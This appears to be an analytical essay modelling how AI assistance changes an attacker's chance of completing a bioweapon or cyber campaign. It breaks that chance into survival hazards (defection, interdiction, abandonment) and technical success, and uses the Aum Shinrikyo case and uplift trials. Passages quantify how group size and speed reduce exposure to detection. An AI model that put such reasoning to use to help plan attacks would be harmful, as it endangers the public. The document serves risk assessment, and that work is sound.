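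The timing of exposure also matters for an attack. Hagen points out that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. A member who confesses the day after the attack has not reduced the group's survival probability.

### Fewer people or less time

AI assistance might replace a specialist whom the group would otherwise have to recruit, which would lower the hazard, h. Faster work lowers the required duration, T. The two effects can look similar in an assessment because defection's contribution to H is the risk per person per month, times the number of people, times the number of months. Halving either the number of people or the number of months halves this contribution, but halving the number of months also halves the contributions from interdiction and abandonment.

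The table compares the two for a twelve-month campaign with a total hazard of 0.05 a month, assuming that only defection depends on the size of the group.

| Change | Survival if defection is a tenth of the hazard | Survival if defection is three-fifths of the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 55% |
| Half the people | 57% | 66% |
| Half the time | 74% | 74% |
| Both | 75% | 81% |

Groups often have to choose between having fewer members and finishing sooner, because fewer people take longer to do the same work. Suppose a project needs 24 person-months, each member adds 0.01 a month to the hazard of defection, and the other hazards total 0.03 a month. Two people need twelve months and have a 55% chance of lasting that long. Four people need six months and have a 66% chance. Defection contributes 0.24 to the cumulative hazard H in both cases, but the larger group is exposed to the other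 hazards for half as long. This assumes that four people work twice as fast as two and that recruiting the extra two adds no risk.

Suppose a tool halves the work to 12 person-months. Two people can finish in six months and have a 74% chance of lasting that long. One person working alone needs a year and has a 70% chance, with no partner who might defect. Working alone is safer if each member of a pair adds more than 0.015 a month to the hazard. Crediting the tool with both a one-person group and a six-month schedule would count the same saving twice.

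If a group changes size during the campaign, the analyst has to add up the person-months, as in Grimes's corrected model. A group with six members for four months and three for the next eight accumulates 48 person-months. Multiplying the final three members by the full twelve months gives 36, which makes the group look safer than it was. Grimes also suggests that rapid removal of conspirators would cause panic and disunity, which would raise the risk from each person who remained.

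### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo does not fit a model in which attackers fail mainly because they run out of time. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* reports that the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and sprayed a biological agent at several sites that year. The agent was harmless and nobody noticed the attacks. By 1992 the cult had switched to another agent, which it released over a neighbourhood in 1993. Residents complained about the smell, but no one was hurt.

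Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum Shinrikyo. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, notes that the cult failed despite impressive resources, dedicated personnel and high motivation. The fullest account comes from a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that the team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row. The team suggested that a lack of hands-on skill may explain at least one of the failures.

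The cult carried out its attacks in 1990 and 1993, but they failed, so this is much better evidence about the chance of technical success than about the risk of exit. For a similar group with a 95% chance of lasting long enough and a 2% chance of technical success, the overall chance of success is 1.90%. Halving the time needed raises this to only 1.95%, while doubling the chance of technical success raises it to 3.8%.

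Working faster could still have helped the cult by allowing more attempts, if it was failing through bad luck or learning from its mistakes. Its repeated failures suggest instead that it lacked a necessary skill, though a few attempts can't rule out bad luck.

Aum is a single case, and analysts know about its biological programme partly because the cult was so persistent. A lone amateur who would stop after two months has little in common with it. Righetti also cautions that many claims about the difficulty of such work come from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have since become simpler. A group with Aum's commitment might therefore have a higher chance of technical success today, which would make each month it saved more valuable.

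The case also shows why an analyst should ask what attackers do after they abandon a method. Aum turned to chemical weapons and later released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. In a model that covered only the biological programme, the group would appear to have stopped being a threat.

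## Adding time savings to an assessment of AI assistance

Most published assessments of AI misuse have no term for the length of a campaign. They estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how likely each is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack would do. If an AI tool only makes the work faster, the assessment leaves out that benefit unless one of these estimates includes it. Before adding a survival probability, an analyst therefore needs to know how much of the time saved is already in the estimates.

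### Where existing models put time

The model in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* multiplies six numbers:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money
- the share who could do the laboratory work if nobody interfered
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, including detection
- the rate at which such people try each year
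- the chance that a release becomes an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

None of these is a duration. The perseverance curve stays outside the equation and only helps Righetti estimate the laboratory success rate. The risk of arrest is part of the third number, the operational success rate, which is fixed at 65% for biologists with doctorates and 26% for everyone else. (The text gives 50% for novices at one point, but the tables use 26%.)

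These operational rates stay the same in the scenario where AI helps with both laboratory work and planning. Righetti reasons that easier laboratory work lets less capable people reach the operational stage, which roughly cancels out the help they get there. That is a sensible guess, but under it, a tool that halves the length of a campaign would not change the risk of arrest.

The size of this omission depends on how much of the operational risk grows with the campaign's length. One of Righetti's methods assumes four obstacles, each with a 30% chance of stopping the attacker, which gives an operational success rate of 24%. Halving the campaign's length raises that rate to 29% if only one obstacle, avoiding detection, depends on time, and to 49% if all four do. Holding the rate constant therefore leaves out a factor of between 1.2 and 2 for novices.

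The evidence for the operational rate includes the claim that lone actors last 1,900 days before arrest, although the same researchers later called the gap between lone actors and groups spurious. This does little harm here, because Righetti uses the figure only as an upper bound and settles on a much lower rate. Turning the figure into a hazard would do more harm, because it gives 0.19 a year, well below the range of 0.5 to 1.6 estimated earlier from plots.

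Some of the report's tables also label the operational success rate as the share who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but the calculation uses it as a success rate. Anyone who believes the label and subtracts the rate from one will conclude that novices have a 74% chance of getting through instead of 26%.

The advantage of this design is that people can easily challenge its assumptions. Eleven outside experts and forecasters entered their own values, which would have been much harder if every phase had a separate hazard.

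*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, from the organisation SaferAI, also leaves duration out of its four factors (attackers, attempts, success and damage). Speed can be counted as more attempts per attacker, which SaferAI calls volume uplift. (Uplift usually means the increase in an attacker's chance of success from AI assistance.) Counting speed this way works well for criminals who move from one victim to the next, since they can use a saved week for another attack.

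An assessment that counts time savings only as extra attempts leaves out that each faster attempt is exposed to detection for less time. If an attempt takes a month and the hazard of detection is 0.5 a month, 61% of attempts escape detection. Attackers who work twice as fast can make twice as many attempts, and 78% of those escape. Their successes rise by a factor of 2.6 rather than 2, as long as detected attackers can try again. Experts may have allowed for the shorter exposure when they estimated the probability of success, but it is impossible to tell from the four factors whether they did. In the one model that nine human experts assessed, they also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, so the number of attempts, through which speed enters the assessment, is one of the least certain factors.

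Zhang's taxonomy sorts attackers by how long they pursue their objective: under a day, up to a week, up to a month, up to six months, or longer. This is useful for designing tests because a developer has to state which attackers a trial represents, and a reader can see that an eight-week trial is weak evidence about people who would work for a year.

The tiers are much less useful for measuring time saved. Cutting a campaign from 175 days to 40 leaves it in the same tier, even though a cut from 190 days to 175 moves it down one. At a 5% monthly exit probability, survival within the one-to-six-month tier would range from 95% for the shortest campaigns to 74% for the longest, and the top tier has no lower limit on survival. The tiers also do not separate the time an attacker is willing to spend from the time the work requires, and AI may reduce the time required without changing how long the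 attacker is willing to continue.

Zhang based the boundaries partly on terrorist planning times and partly on dwell times, and acknowledges that these cover different phases. Zhang also mistakenly writes that the middle half of plots took between 20 and about 95 days to plan, but the upper quartile listed in the paper is 285 days. An analyst who used the shorter range would greatly underestimate how common long plots are.

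### Separating new ability from saved time

AI can raise the chance of success by making the work more likely to succeed or by making the campaign more likely to last. Since P = p × exp(-H), taking logarithms turns the two effects into a sum:

ln(P1/P0) = ln(p1/p0) + (H0 - H1)

Here 0 marks the values without AI and 1 the values with it. The first term represents new ability. The second is the reduction in cumulative hazard, which is due to the time saved if the hazards stay the same. A value of 0.69 in either term doubles the chance of success.

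If AI also changes how many people try, the expected number of successful attacks needs a third term, ln(N1/N0), where N is the number of campaigns. Righetti assumes that novices become twice as likely to try in the AI scenario, because people are more willing to attempt something that looks achievable. For science graduates, this doubling adds 0.69, and the rise in laboratory success from 1% to 11% adds 2.40. If all the operational risk were time-bound, halving the time would have raised operational success from 26% to 51% and added another 0.67. Even on that generous assumption, saved time would account for less than a fifth of the total.

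The most serious difficulty is that trials with a deadline mix the two terms. Righetti's threshold for concern about laboratory help is a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of graduates who finish a trial within three months. By the survey estimates given earlier, a tool that only doubled everyone's speed would raise success in a three-month trial from 0.8% to 3.5%. An analyst who read this as a fourfold increase in ability and then added the time saved would count the same speed-up twice. For an attacker who would have carried on for a year anyway, p would be about 7% with or without the tool.

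There are two ways to avoid this. The trial can run until success rates level off, so that any remaining difference between the groups comes from new ability. Otherwise, the analyst can treat the whole result as a change in p within a fixed period and claim no saving from a shorter campaign.

### A worked example

Suppose a lone attacker needs six months of quiet preparation and then six months of more exposed work. The hazard of interdiction is 0.02 a month in the first phase and 0.06 in the second, and the hazard of abandonment is 0.05 a month throughout. The attacker has no partner who could defect. An attacker who lasts all twelve months has a 2% chance of succeeding.

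The cumulative hazard is 6 × 0.02 + 6 × 0.06 + 12 × 0.05 = 1.08, which gives a survival probability of 34%. The table compares this baseline with cases where an AI tool halves the first phase, shortens the second by a third, raises technical success to 6%, or does all three.

| Case | Months | H | S | p | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 + 6 | 1.08 | 34% | 2% | 0.68% |
| First phase halved | 3 + 6 | 0.87 | 42% | 2% | 0.84% |
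| Second phase also cut by a third | 3 + 4 | 0.65 | 52% | 2% | 1.04% |
| New ability only | 6 + 6 | 1.08 | 34% | 6% | 2.04% |
| Shorter phases and new ability | 3 + 4 | 0.65 | 52% | 6% | 3.13% |

Saving five months multiplies the chance of success by 1.54, and tripling p multiplies it by 3. In the log decomposition, time contributes 0.43 and ability 1.10, so time accounts for 28% of the total. With 34% survival, even instant work would multiply the chance of success by only 2.9, so no time saving could match the effect of tripling p.

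The shorter campaign would contribute more than the improvement in the work if the tool raised p by a factor of less than 1.54. At that factor, which takes p from 2% to about 3.1%, the two contribute equally.

Each effect's contribution in percentage points depends on the order in which the analyst adds the effects. For the same tool, saving five months adds 0.36 points if the analyst counts it before the improvement in p and 1.09 points if the analyst counts it afterward. Logarithms avoid this problem, which is the main reason for using them to divide the credit between the effects.

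The two months saved in the second phase add slightly more to the benefit than the three saved in the first, because the total hazard is 0.11 in an exposed month instead of 0.07. More than half of the benefit, 0.25 out of 0.43, comes from giving the attacker less time to abandon the campaign. The estimate therefore depends most on abandonment, the exit with the weakest evidence.

### Which inputs drive the result

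Halving and doubling each input in turn shows how much the result depends on it. With the central values, AI raises the chance of success by a factor of 4.6, or 2.5 percentage points.

| Input | Ratio if halved | Ratio if doubled | Gain in points if halved | Gain in points if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of interdiction | 4.2 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Hazard of abandonment | 4.1 | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
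| Months saved in each phase | 3.7 | 7.1 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| p with AI | 2.3 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| p without AI | 9.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The two values of p have the largest effect on the ratio, followed by the months saved. (Doubling the months saved removes the first phase altogether, so 7.1 is an extreme case.) The hazards matter less. A higher hazard raises the ratio but lowers the difference in percentage points, so an assessment that reports only one of these measures can make AI seem more or less important, depending on which it reports.

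A factor of two is also a wide range for some inputs and a narrow one for others. The highest plot-based estimate of the hazard of arrest was about three times the lowest. Righetti's 90% range for the share of science graduates who could do the laboratory work runs from 0.1% to 4%, a factor of 40.

The decomposition makes such uncertainties easy to combine, because the variances of independent terms add. Suppose the true rise in p could be three times larger or smaller than the central estimate, and the contribution from time could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.76, both as 90% ranges. If both are roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, time accounts for about 8% of the variance. Knowing exactly how long everything takes would narrow the uncertainty in the final ratio only from a factor of 3.15 either way to a factor of 3, so in this example an analyst with a limited budget would do better to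 spend it on estimating p.

The model's structure can matter as much as its inputs. The next table holds p constant and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Success ratio from saved time |
|---|---|
| Central case | 1.54 |
| The second phase cannot be shortened | 1.23 |
| All risk of interdiction is action-bound | 1.28 |
| Faster work raises the hazard of interdiction by half | 1.32 |
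| Abandonment depends on failures instead of months | 1.20 |
| Abandonment follows Righetti's perseverance curve | 2.05 |

Four of the five changes reduce the value of speed, including the easily overlooked one about failures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), on a pilot trial at Los Alamos, considers a highly dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after a recent failure. This attacker would have an 82% chance of continuing after twenty failures, whether those failures took two months or two years. If AI makes failures happen sooner but doesn't reduce their number, it doesn't make this attacker more likely to continue.

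The perseverance curve has the opposite effect. Under it, 8% of people who have worked for a month are still working after a year, compared with 55% under a constant abandonment hazard of 0.05. The choice between them should depend on the attacker, since a constant hazard of 0.05 describes someone far more persistent than most of the people in Righetti's model.

### How much time AI saves

The example assumed that AI halves the duration of one phase and cuts that of another by a third. No published trial has measured anything as long as a campaign, so an analyst has to extrapolate from shorter tasks.

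The time savings can be large for office work on a computer. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI agent on four tasks involving the rules for who may sign in to a company's systems. People with the agent took 43% less time in total with the same accuracy. They saved 60% on one task and 31% on another. This is good evidence that AI can speed up some technical work, but the tasks were narrow and the agent was designed for them.

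Laboratory work gives a weaker result. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants with AI finished the cell-growing task six days sooner, but that figure includes people who never finished, as if they had taken the whole trial. Since 69% of the AI group finished the task, compared with 55% of the others, part of the six-day difference comes from more people finishing, not from people finishing faster. Using both the six days and the higher success rate in a model would therefore count some of the benefit twice.

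The participants also worked on several tasks in parallel, so Hong and colleagues treat the figure as a sign of general efficiency rather than a measure of speed. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to request the right ones. There was no significant time saving on the other tasks or on the whole sequence. However, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the whole sequence, so it could easily have missed a useful saving there.

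Saving six days would in any case make little difference to survival. Even at the highest hazard in the worked example, 0.11 a month, it multiplies the chance of lasting by only 1.02.

The evidence for new ability is stronger, at least for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the success rates is closer to 3.4. The internet-only group's scores barely improved as they spent longer on the problems, while the AI group's rose on most of the tests. This suggests that AI gave people answers they would not have reached with a few more hours, so the gain belongs in p rather than T.

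AI developers also report mostly on ability. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic places the model below the next threshold, which is replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Both thresholds describe what someone can do, not how long it takes. In a post on the biology safeguards of the related model Fable 5, Anthropic likewise describes significant uplift as capabilities that an attacker could not find elsewhere. *Section 2*, a summary of the company's tests of the earlier Mythos Preview, gives the results of a virology trial as scores rather than times. The average score was 0.27 without AI and 0.68 in the best-performing group with AI.

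One exception is Anthropic's statement that its protein design experts used Mythos 5 to speed up aspects of drug design by about ten times. This is a company's account of its own specialists, and the figure applies only to parts of the process. If those parts had taken half of the original time, the whole process would be 1.8 times as fast, or 1.2 times as fast if they had taken a fifth.

Estimates of time saved are least reliable when they come from people's impressions. In a study of 1,237 people, *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) found that participants expected AI to make simple mental tasks significantly faster, but it made no difference to how long they took. They predicted their own unaided times accurately and did not make the same mistake about help from another person. Longer tasks may be different, but survey answers about how much time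 AI saves are poor evidence for k.

Those participants reported that the work took less effort with AI. If attackers feel the same, AI could lower the hazard of abandonment without shortening the campaign. Evidence from harder tasks gives little support for this. The two groups in the laboratory trial reported similar effort, and in the study of biology problems, responses written with AI showed more frustration.

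### From faster tasks to a shorter campaign

Suppose AI saves 43% of the time on computer tasks, as in the trial on sign-in rules, and these tasks fill half of the first phase in the worked example. The rest of that phase and all of the second consist of waiting, practical work and obtaining things. AI then saves 1.3 months out of twelve, which raises survival from 34% to 37%. The assumed cuts to both phases raised it to 52%.

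The time saving could be larger, because AI systems have improved a great deal since the 2025 trials. A tool that prevented one failed attempt at a long practical step might save more time than any amount of faster reading, and Hong and colleagues found that people with AI needed fewer attempts at the task they finished sooner. The saving could also be smaller, because the computer tasks may not be on the critical path.

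The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it provides no evidence about how AI affects those stages, which may be among the slowest and most exposed parts of a real campaign. A trial that recorded the time to each milestone, including failures and waits, would be much more useful for estimating H than another measure of final success. Until one exists, I would calculate a low case from measured tasks only and report larger savings as a separate scenario.

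### What a reviewer should check

A common error is to apply a time saving on some tasks to the whole campaign. In the worked example, cutting all twelve months by 43% would raise survival to 54%, 17 percentage points more than if the saving applied only to computer work in the first phase. A reviewer should ask for a list of phases with the months saved in each, and be suspicious if every phase shrinks by the same percentage.

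Abandonment is easy to count twice, because estimates of technical success often include it already. Righetti's 1% estimate for science graduates is an average over people who give up at different times. Multiplying it by a survival probability that also includes abandonment understates the chance of success and overstates the value of speed. In the example, counting abandonment twice would cut the chance of success by 45% and raise the ratio due to saved time from 1.20 to 1.54. If p already includes people giving up, S should cover only interdiction and defection, and any effect of speed on perseverance belongs in p.

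Every hazard should come with a source or a clear statement that it is a guess. The reviewer also needs to know which population it describes, when timing starts and which exits it includes. The hazards in the worked example are invented, but they can still be compared with the evidence. The interdiction hazard sums to 0.48 over the year, just below the range from American plots, which would be reasonable for a somewhat careful amateur.

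The word "uplift" needs a definition wherever it appears next to a number. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term because the word doesn't specify a study's design, the quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. A claim of "fourfold uplift" might refer to odds, success rates, speed or the number of attacks. Only a ratio of success rates can be used directly as p1/p0, and only if the trial's deadline did not make faster work show up as a higher success rate.

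A trial in which nobody succeeds may have been too small. The Los Alamos paper suggests at least 100 people using AI as a reasonable starting point for detecting something that happens about 1% of the time. A group of 100 would still have a 37% chance of containing no such case, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people.

Finally, a ratio is hard to interpret without its baseline. The 4.6-fold increase in the worked example is a rise from 0.7% to 3.1%. A skilled attacker who already has an 80% chance of lasting the whole campaign and a 50% chance of technical success would succeed 40% of the time, and no tool could multiply that by more than 2.5, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.
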